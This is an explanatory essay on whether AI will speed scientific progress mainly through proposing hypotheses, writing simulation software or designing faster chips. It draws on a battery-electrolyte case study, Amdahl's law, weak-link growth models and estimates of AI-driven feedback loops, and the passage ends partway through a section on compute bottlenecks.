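# Whether AI Would Speed Technological Progress Mainly Through Hypotheses, Simulation Software or Faster Hardware

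## The three routes and the stages of research they act on

Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up science and technology in at least three ways. It can propose ideas and help to test them, and it can write the software researchers use to simulate the world and analyse data. It can also design faster computer chips, which speed up every kind of research that relies on computing. Researchers and companies already use AI for all three, but they disagree about which will contribute most to progress. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long a laboratory test takes, and partly because they mean different things by "most".

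Research runs through a chain of stages. Someone asks a question, forms a hypothesis about the answer, designs a test, runs a computation or an experiment, analyses the results, validates them (checks in the world, by experiment, trial or proof, that they hold) and finally puts them to use. In practice researchers go back and forth, and a failed test often sends them off to find a new hypothesis. The bottleneck is the stage whose slowness most limits the speed of the whole. AI can act on the chain by three routes:

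- On the Hypothesis route, AI proposes what might be true or what might work, and chooses and runs tests of it.
- On the Software route, AI writes or improves programs that simulate, predict or analyse.
- On the Hardware route, AI designs chips that do more computation per second, per dollar or per watt.

The search for a better battery electrolyte shows which stage of research each route acts on. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between a battery's two electrodes. Batteries with an electrode of pure lithium metal could store more energy than today's, but the electrolyte breaks down at both electrodes, using up lithium at one and damaging the other. Chemists try to prevent this by adding a few per cent of another molecule that leaves a protective film on the electrodes. They still find such additives largely by trial and error.

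| Stage | In the electrolyte search | Route that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which additive lets a lithium-metal cell survive high voltage? | Mostly left to people |
| Hypothesis | Molecules of a certain family will form a good film | Hypothesis |
| Design of a test | Pick the molecules, doses and voltages | Hypothesis |
| Computation | Calculate each molecule's properties and rank the library | Software, Hardware |
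| Experiment | Build cells, then charge and discharge them | Hypothesis, where AI runs the laboratory |
| Analysis | Find out which calculated property predicts a long life | Software, Hypothesis |
| Validation | Test larger cells for longer | None directly |
| Use | Manufacture, safety approval, sale | None directly |

### The electrolyte search by each route

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the Hypothesis route in *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*. They collected 822 fluorine-containing molecules from the literature and used a language model to propose relatives of them, which gave a library of 24,327. Five other language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the molecules for which the team had a full set of calculated properties. Five graduate students with battery experience scored the top-ranked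 molecules without knowing which model had picked each one. The team bought and tested three molecules, put the results into a new prompt, and tested six more from the models' next round of picks.

Two of the nine molecules did very well. Cells with either additive kept at least 78.9% of their capacity after 80 cycles of charging and discharging at 4.7 volts, against 11.3% for the plain electrolyte. Five of the six second-round molecules also passed a 60% mark, which only one of the first three had reached. These results are encouraging and show that such a loop can find good additives, but nine molecules is a small sample. The team also had no comparison group of molecules that chemists had picked without the models, so we can't tell how much time the models saved.

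On the Software route, AI would write the programs that chemists use to study the same molecules. One standard tool is molecular dynamics, which computes how atoms push and pull on each other from moment to moment. Writing its input scripts is slow, specialised work. *MDAgent2* (2026) describes a system that writes the scripts, runs them and corrects its own errors. *ChatAtom* (2026) describes one that turns a plain-language request into a complete simulation without the user writing any code. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on electrolyte simulations, lists similar systems for proteins and polymers, but adds that electrolytes raise their own problems, such as solvent molecules and other ions competing for places next to the lithium.

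In *ChatAtom*, the system also formed hypotheses and tested them in simulation, so the boundary between the routes is not always sharp. A workable rule is to classify each case by what the AI produced. A claim or a choice of test belongs to the Hypothesis route, a program to the Software route, and a chip design to the Hardware route.

On the Hardware route, AI designs a chip and does not work on the chemistry at all. The chip lets the same ranking program process more molecules in a day, or the same number for less money.

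### Simulations and learned simulators

A simulation is a program that computes how a physical, biological or social system would behave. *The Scientist and the Simulator*, an essay by the research engineer Melissa Du, describes several levels of detail for simulating matter. Computers can solve the full equations of quantum physics only for tens of atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behaviour of the electrons, can handle hundreds. Classical molecular dynamics replaces the electrons with simple rules for the forces between atoms and can handle millions. Each method that handles more atoms is less accurate. A chemist might use DFT to estimate how readily one additive molecule takes up an electron, and molecular dynamics to see whether the molecule gets close to the lithium ions in a crowded liquid.

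A learned simulator is a model trained on data or past simulations to predict a result directly, without solving the equations step by step. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, where physics-based programs need hours on a supercomputer. But Du points out that its developers trained it on the output of decades of physics-based weather modelling, so the theory came first. Biology has much less theory of this kind to learn from, and its laboratory data are noisy and are slow and expensive to collect.

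The electrolyte search also used learned simulators. In *Extracting a nitrile-centered, ether-assisted motif hierarchy for lithium-battery electrolyte design*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose team includes employees of the battery maker CATL, ran DFT on about 100,000 molecules. They trained models to predict five of the calculated properties, then used the models to score nearly a billion molecules. For molecules in this larger library that the models had not been trained on, the predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the DFT values. Running DFT on the whole library in the time taken for the first 100,000 molecules would have required computers roughly 10,000 times faster, so in this case software substituted for a very large advance in hardware.

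The models predict DFT output, though, not battery life, and Xia and colleagues call the five properties proxies. One of them is the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital, which indicates how easily the molecule takes up an electron. Yin and colleagues found that across their nine additives, this energy was barely related to how reversibly the cells could deposit and strip lithium. The two groups also favor opposite values. Xia and colleagues give higher scores to molecules that resist taking up an electron, which they treat as a sign of stability. But the two best additives in the cell tests had the lowest orbital energies of the nine, and at least one of them seems to work by breaking down early and leaving a fluorine-rich film behind. Faster chips let researchers rank more molecules by a given score, but choosing the score belongs to the Hypothesis route.

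### How a chip comes about

A chip begins as a specification, which sets what it must compute, how fast, and with how much power. In logic design, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a special programming language, and software turns the description into a network of logic gates. In verification, they look for errors by simulating the design on huge numbers of inputs or by proving that it behaves correctly. This takes up a large part of the effort, because a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip can cost millions of dollars and delay the project by months. Layout gives every gate and wire a position within limits on area, heat and signal delay, and meeting one limit can make another harder to meet. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. The factory then builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, in hundreds of steps that commonly take three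 months or more.

AI that designs chips can shorten the work before tape-out, but it does little to shorten the months of manufacturing or the time companies need to build data centres and fill them with the new chips. Although designing chips is a very indirect way to get a single result, such as a better electrolyte, faster chips help every field that uses computation. That includes AI development, so this route could create a feedback loop in which AI improves the chips that later AI runs on.

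### Testing, approval and adoption as the real limit

A rival answer is that physical testing, approval and adoption set the pace, rather than any of the three routes. The electrolyte search gives this answer a good deal of support. Yin and colleagues tested nine of their 24,327 candidates and stopped after two rounds, citing time and cost. Some of that time went to charging and discharging cells, which has nothing to do with computers. Their small cells took about an hour to charge and an hour to discharge, so 80 cycles take about a week. The larger cells needed around ten hours per cycle, or about eleven days for the 26 cycles reported. A laboratory can run many cells side by side, but a car battery has to last for years, and parallel tests don't shorten the time it takes to watch one age.

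Du makes the same case for medicine, where over 90% of the drugs that work in mice fail in human trials. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) quotes the chemist Connor Coley's remark that every computed proposal "eventually collides with the physical world", and adds that some major physics instruments take decades to build. His concession carries some weight because he oversees research at Google and has good reason to be optimistic about AI. Even ordinary laboratory work can stall. Codon's 2023 essay *AI for Science* mentions two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, that needed a year to work out why the same protocol gave them different results.

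Better proposals weaken the rival answer somewhat, because they reduce the number of tests needed. If the hit rate, the share of candidates that work, rises from one in thirty to one in three, a laboratory needs on average three tests to find a success instead of thirty. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) credits computer screening with this kind of saving, although its own search for solvents for lithium–air batteries ended with 390 candidates, far more than the nine molecules that the additive team was able to test. Robots can also take over the bench work, as the robot scientist Adam did in the 2000s. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so physical testing is not an obstacle. The rival answer is therefore strongest in fields like medicine, where tests are slow and simulations are poor.

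### Where the ideas came from

Adoption was already a problem for the first program of this kind, DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965. It worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks a molecule apart and weighs the fragments. *HEURISTIC DENDRAL* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the program's method. It first looks for patterns that prove or rule out certain groups of atoms, then generates every structure that fits. It predicts the spectrum of each structure using a rough model of the spectrometer, and ranks the structures by how well the predictions match the data. In one trial, the first step alone cut 698 possible structures to three, including the correct one. DENDRAL formed hypotheses and used a small simulator to rank them, so two of the routes were mixed from the start. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, moved from explaining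 single spectra to forming general rules. *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, presents this work as first steps towards theory formation.

Chemists hardly used the program. Looking back in *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) judged its impact on organic chemistry "quite limited" and doubted that many chemists knew it existed. They guessed that the reasons included its price, the time it took to learn, and the fact that chemists spend much of their day in the laboratory. They also admitted that it worked best on smaller problems, where experts needed the least help.

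The idea behind the Hardware route is just as old. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines (Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*). The well-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's "machine" covers both circuits and programs, so the argument applies to software as much as to chips. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth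 century.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the question in 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, without choosing between the routes. Karnofsky imagines AI that automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. In this account, the bottleneck is the scarcity of human minds, and AI that can copy itself removes it. The rival answer differs from Karnofsky's on this point. The essay's sample tasks, such as reading papers and designing experiments or manufacturing processes, are all desk work, and adding more minds does not speed up physical processes such as the ageing of a battery.

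### Four meanings of "mainly"

The claim that AI will speed progress mainly by one route has four possible meanings, and the main route may differ between them.

- The largest share of the total speed-up. This looks at a whole period and asks how much of the gain each route brought. It is harder to work out than it sounds, because gains multiply. If better software makes a ranking ten times faster and better chips make it ten times faster again, the total is a hundredfold, and taking away either one leaves only tenfold. A common solution is to divide the gain on a logarithmic scale, which here gives each route half.
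- The largest gain from the next unit of AI effort. A laboratory that can rank a billion molecules but test only nine gets little from a faster chip, even if faster chips brought most of its gains in the past. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part's share of the total time allows.
- The earliest effect. A chemist can ask a language model for candidate additives this afternoon. A chip whose design starts this afternoon will probably take years to reach a data centre.
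- The largest effect in the long run. This is what Good and Karnofsky had in mind. The Hardware route has a better claim here than under the other meanings, since its gains reach every field that computes and can feed back into AI itself, but only if computing is still what holds research up by then.

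## What simple models say about speeding up one stage

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program whose steps mostly have to run one after another. The same reasoning applies to any job with several stages. Suppose one stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, while the other stages take as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives

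total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the time that is unchanged, and f/s is the time the faster stage still takes. The total speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI and hardware design, gives an example in which writing the design takes a fifth of a project's time. An AI that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.235 times faster, and an AI that writes it instantly would raise this only to 1.25. The fifth is an assumption, as are the shares in the two projects below.

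### Two invented projects

The table covers two 100-week projects, one by a laboratory team and the other by a team that works entirely on computers. It gives the length of each stage and the speed-up of the whole project when that stage alone becomes ten times faster.

| Stage | Laboratory project, weeks | Speed-up | Computational project, weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 10 | 1.10x | 20 | 1.22x |
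| Writing code | 20 | 1.22x | 40 | 1.56x |
| Waiting for computation | 10 | 1.10x | 30 | 1.37x |
| Experiments | 45 | 1.68x | 0 | none |
| Analysis and approval | 15 | 1.16x | 10 | 1.10x |
| The first three together | 40 | 1.56x | 90 | 5.26x |

In the laboratory project, faster coding saves more time than faster hypotheses or faster chips because coding takes twice as long as the stage that either of those speeds up. None of the three saves much time. Making all three stages ten times faster still leaves 64 weeks of work, 45 of them spent on experiments. Running the experiments ten times faster would save more time than all three improvements combined.

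The computational team doesn't have to wait for laboratory work, so the three gains together cut the project from 100 weeks to 19, a speedup of about 5.3. That is about twice the speedup you get by multiplying the separate gains (1.22 × 1.56 × 1.37 = 2.6), because every stage that shrinks leaves the others with a larger share of the remaining time. Faster coding matters most. Without it the project takes 55 weeks, compared with 46 without faster computation and 37 without faster hypotheses.

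Real fields differ about as much as these two projects do. The turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could handle 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow a speed-up of about 10x. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy guesses 30%, or about 1.4x, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. These figures are rough, and Duraisamy accepts that the shares could shift as AI improves. But the gap would remain large even if AI could handle half of the work in aviation, because the speed-up there would still be at most 2x.

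This form of the law applies to stages that follow one another. If the laboratory team wrote its code while the experiments ran, the project would take 80 weeks, and faster coding would save no time. Overlapping the stages can therefore shorten a project even when no stage gets faster, as *Between Spark and Silicon* also notes for chip design.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

In the models so far, a faster stage produces the same output sooner. Better hypotheses also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a team runs tests until one succeeds, and each test succeeds with probability p. The team must run at least one test, and with probability 1 − p that test fails and the team is back where it started. The expected number of tests, E, therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, so doubling p halves the expected number of tests.

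In the laboratory project, tenfold faster hypotheses with double the hit rate cut the experiments to 22.5 weeks and the project to 68.5, a speed-up of 1.46x, compared with 1.10x from faster hypotheses alone. Doubling the hit rate without forming hypotheses any faster would give 1.29x, more than tenfold faster coding gives. If hypotheses come ten times faster, the hit rate has to rise by only a quarter, say from 10% to 12.5%, for the Hypothesis route to match tenfold faster coding.

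Laboratories that test in batches gain less from better hypotheses. A team that tests nine candidates at once, as many as Yin and colleagues tested in their whole electrolyte search, needs an average of 1.63 batches to find at least one success with a hit rate of 10%, and 1.15 with a hit rate of 20%. The better hypotheses therefore cut experimental time by about 29% instead of half, and the project's speed-up falls from 1.46x to about 1.29x.

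Software can also reduce the number of experiments. If AI writes code ten times faster and the resulting simulations replace half of the experiments, the laboratory project takes 59.5 weeks, a speed-up of 1.68x. Even a fairly crude simulation can be good enough for this. Suppose one candidate in ten works, and a simulation passes 80% of the good candidates and 35% of the bad ones. About one in five of those that pass will work, which is double the original rate. But the simulation has to predict the right property, and the orbital energies in the electrolyte search were a doubtful guide.

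The extra simulations also need computing time. If they double the wait for computation from 10 weeks to 20, the speed-up drops from 1.68x to 1.44x. Chips that are ten times faster then raise it to 1.94x. The Hardware route contributes much more here than the 1.10x it gives alone, but only because the software uses the chips for simulations that save laboratory work.

People often don't use faster computers to finish early. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's 1988 point that people can use the extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A laboratory team with faster chips might simulate ten times as many candidates and still wait ten weeks for the results. The project finishes sooner only if the wider search raises the hit rate. If the hit rate doubles, the project speeds up by 1.29x.

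The ranking of the three routes therefore depends mostly on which of them shortens the 45 weeks of experiments, and much less on how fast AI does its own stage.

### Weak links

Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common form is

Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the output, each X is the amount done of one task, and the weights a add up to 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task done in huge amounts adds almost nothing to the sum, and the tasks done in tiny amounts, which economists call weak links, make up most of it.

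The table applies the formula to tasks with a combined weight of 40%, the share that the three routes have in the laboratory project.

| Elasticity σ | Output when these tasks improve tenfold | Output when they improve without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19x | 1.19x |
| 0.5 | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 1 | 2.51x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 3.48x | No ceiling |

The row for an elasticity of 0.5 is Amdahl's law, because r is then −1 and the formula becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s). Amdahl's law isn't the most pessimistic case, since it assumes that a team can put every week it saves on coding into the next stage. A lower elasticity fits a laboratory where people can't easily switch jobs, such as one where a programmer with spare time can't run the battery tests. An elasticity above 1 fits work in which good simulations can replace experiments.

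Aghion, Jones and Jones applied a weak-link formula to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate and people still earn about two thirds of all income. The automated goods become so cheap that they make up only a third of output by value. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The economists add that the same force can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

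*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example relevant to the Hardware route. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is a good reason to doubt that faster chips alone would speed up progress in proportion. It is a weaker argument against the Hypothesis route, because choosing what to test is one of the tasks that AI would take over.

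Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure how much weak links have mattered by asking what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. By their estimate, 87% of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. If research works the same way, a faster chip that runs the same program contributes less than a program that moves a task from the laboratory bench to the computer. Faster chips also help move tasks to the computer, since in this model machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. The 87% estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks machines had taken over in which year, a step they call "heroic".

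In their forecasts, growth depends heavily on the last few human tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than they assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% that the post attributes to the pair's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links.

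The Hardware route would speed progress more if computing made up a larger share of research, as it would if other fields came to work like machine learning. Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson estimated how computer vision research turns people and computing equipment into new results, and found that deep-learning research relies much more on capital than traditional research does. This matters because a laboratory can buy computers far faster than a country can train scientists. In an invented example with an elasticity of substitution of 1, ten times more computing raises output by 26% in a field where computing has a weight of 10%, and doubles it where the weight is 30%. For AI research itself, economists disagree about how far computing power can replace researchers.

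### Which stages AI helps

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing candidates and testing them. They assign these stages productivities α, β, γ and δ, and multiply them to get the productivity of science. The design term, γ, is the hit rate, or the chance that a proposed candidate passes its test, so the expected length of the search is 1/γ. The testing term, δ, is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

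Because the four terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, however slow the others are. The model therefore predicts larger gains from AI than Amdahl's law does, partly because it measures output per scientist. A team with better candidates needs fewer people for testing, even if the project takes almost as long. But the hit rate is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If a third of a team's candidates already work, better designs can at most triple its output, whereas a drug search with one hit in ten thousand has far more to gain.

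The economists see the largest gains so far in design. They borrow a rule of thumb from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI suits a problem when there are too many possible answers to try them all, the goal is clear enough to train a model on, and there is plenty of real or simulated data. Predicting protein shapes meets all three conditions, but guessing a new law of physics does not, because there are few past examples to learn from. They expect AI to help with testing mainly through robots. Machine learning moves fastest of the fields they compare, since researchers can test a new design by running the code, while medical researchers have to wait for clinical trials.

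Agrawal and colleagues describe a case that shows how a large gain in computing can leave the slow stage untouched. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that picks out porous crystals for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the chosen crystals would bind the gas well, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that the aim was to try out methods, not to identify new materials conclusively. Either way, the simulations have not yet saved much laboratory work. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that after the protein model AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

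The weakest part of the chapter is its assumption that human judgement will stay hard for AI to match for about ten years, and a footnote gives good reason to doubt it. On ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, leading models struggled to pass 9% in early 2024. By January 2026, the best systems solved 54% of a harder version, compared with 60% for an individual person. If AI becomes good at judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, the Hypothesis route will gain the most.

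### How much of a project is thinking?

The biologist Ran Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to argue against the Hypothesis route in his mid-2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes to steps that AI barely speeds up. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some have to grow old before they provide useful data. Ethics boards, lawyers and peer reviewers add more months.

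The 5% is an illustration, but some evidence bears on it. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior biomedical researchers how long each part of one of their own projects had taken. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and "cognitive" tasks filled 73% of that time. This figure and Blekhman's measure different things, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except running the experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and the wait for peer review. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. AI can save the six hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks is waiting time. The eight researchers also ranked reading and summarising the literature among their quickest tasks, which fits Blekhman's small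 share.

The same paper adds a useful term to Amdahl's law, for time that nothing can compress:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

Its example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which go to biological processes such as cell growth. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster speeds up the project about 3x. Making the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster speeds it up only 1.3x. Doing both speeds it up 10x, and biological processes take 3 of the remaining 3.6 months. Seven of the eight researchers thought these assumptions were too optimistic about how much AI would speed up hypotheses and experiments. But Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out two effects that could shorten even the 3 months of biological processes: simulations that replace experiments, and AI that picks better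 experiments so that fewer are needed.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) builds a much more hopeful case on effects like these. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, but he takes the bottlenecks seriously. He lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He argues that these hold intelligence back a great deal at first, but that over time it "routes around" them, for instance by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. The AI he describes is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods of measurement.

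Amodei's main evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more and better researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

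Hindsight makes the CRISPR example seem more convincing than it is. In the 1980s, biologists knew of many odd features of bacteria, and most never led to a useful tool. An AI would have had to pick the right one or test a great many. Amodei's reasons for expecting 10x rather than 100x also support part of Blekhman's case. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and some experiments need a minimum number of rounds however clever the experimenter is.

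Amodei has the better argument on clinical trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and telling a small benefit from chance takes a huge number of patients. Under the usual statistical formula, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Better hypotheses would therefore make trials cheaper and less likely to fail. They would not shorten trials that have to follow patients for years, such as those for anti-ageing drugs. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will help there.

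Blekhman writes about the AI tools of 2026, while Amodei writes about a future system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. But they also disagree about whether better thinking reduces the amount of testing, which laboratories could check fairly cheaply. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests testing two or three of an AI's lower-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates succeed no more often, the ranking does not improve the hit rate.

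Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Much of the time saved came from an on-site animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed-up came from the laboratory, not the AI. That may be true of Capable so far, but a faster laboratory also makes the AI more valuable. If the experiments in the invented laboratory project ran ten times faster, the project would take 59.5 weeks, and coding would take up a third of that time. Tenfold faster coding would then speed up the shortened project by 1.43x, compared with 1.22x with experiments at their original speed.

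## Models in which AI improves the computers it runs on

In the invented laboratory project, chips ten times faster cut the work only from 100 weeks to 91, because the team spent just ten weeks waiting for computation. That estimate leaves out the AI models that propose hypotheses and write code, which also run on chips. With ten times the computing power, the team could run ten times as many copies of these models, or larger models that think for longer. If this also made the hypotheses and the coding ten times faster and doubled the hit rate, the project would take 41.5 weeks, a speed-up of 2.4x. These assumptions are optimistic, since ten times as many copies of a model rarely finish a job ten times sooner. But the example shows why the Hardware route could matter far more than its direct effect on simulation suggests.

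The effect can also reinforce itself, because some of those AI researchers can work on improving AI and chips. Good made this argument in 1965. Others have recently split the feedback loop into parts and tried to quantify each.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI improves AI software, such as the algorithms that train a model or the data it learns from. In the second, AI improves chip technology by doing the research now done at companies like Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and even mine the raw materials. The table gives their estimates for each loop, which they call very rough.

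| | AI software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely order of automation | First | Second | Last |
| Main time lag | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Years to build factories |
| Doublings of output per doubling of research input | About 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | About 5 in the past, probably fewer with AI | About 1 or a little more |
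| Chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room left before physical limits | About 10¹² | About 10⁶ | About 10⁵ on Earth |

The last row measures effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. A program that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result raises effective compute tenfold, and so does a chip that is ten times faster.

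The order in which AI automates these jobs depends on how easily it can learn each one. AI companies can watch their own engineers work, generate their own training data and check much of the output automatically. Chip research also happens largely on computers, but specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another inside companies that don't build AI, and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

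The chip technology loop is wider than the Hardware route as defined here, because it includes research on manufacturing, such as better machines for printing circuits, as well as chip design. Forethought points out that design improvements take effect sooner, since a factory can often start on a new design without refitting, whereas improving ASML's machines means building and installing new ones. The figure of five doublings covers all hardware research, so it is a poor guide to what better designs alone would bring.

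The physical limits are guesses of varying quality. The estimate for chips is about a hundredfold improvement within today's technology and a millionfold in all, if engineers get close to the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The software estimate rests on a comparison with people. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, and a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴, then software could improve by a factor of 100,000 just by matching human learning. The other factor of ten million represents the supposed room for improvement beyond the human brain, and nobody has good evidence for that number.

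### The returns parameter

Whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on whether adding researchers makes up for problems getting harder. The returns parameter, r, measures this as the number of times output doubles when total research to date doubles.

Take the software loop, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. To double the software's efficiency, these researchers must multiply the total research done so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, with twice the workforce to do it:

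time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so a workforce twice as large needs twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, and the time falls by 29%. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | 1st doubling, months | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
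| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

At 1.2, the central estimate for software, progress accelerates gently. Ten doublings, or a gain of about a thousandfold, take a little over six years instead of ten. The uncertainty matters more than the central estimate. At 0.4, the bottom of the range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and the loop would soon be too slow to matter in practice. At 3.6, the top of the range, each doubling would take about 60% as long as the one before.

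Later work has raised the estimates slightly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. But companies were adding people and computing power at the same time in the years such estimates cover, so it is hard to tell how much adding people alone would have achieved.

A software loop with an r of 0.7 and a chip loop with an r of 0.6 would each fade alone, but they can accelerate together. If half of the AI researchers work on software and half on chips, the two loops' values of r add up to 1.3, because the number of researchers the company can run depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. The acceleration is still limited by how fast factories can make the new chips. Forethought therefore puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software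 and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The Hardware route has its strongest case in a Forethought scenario where software improves very fast but stalls after a gain of about a thousandfold, so any further acceleration has to come from chips and factories. In another scenario, a software feedback loop produces a gain of a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. Better chips would still matter in that scenario, but AI software would have come first and produced most of the early gains.

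### Whether scarce computing power would stop the software loop

The table of doublings assumes that research needs only researchers. AI research also needs experiments, in which a company trains models to test an idea, and these use a lot of computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may end up waiting for chips, much as the electrolyte team waited for its cells.

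Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this. Their model is

rate of software progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K the computing power used for research and L the labour of people and AI. F is the weak-link formula from economics, with an elasticity of substitution σ between computing and labour. φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

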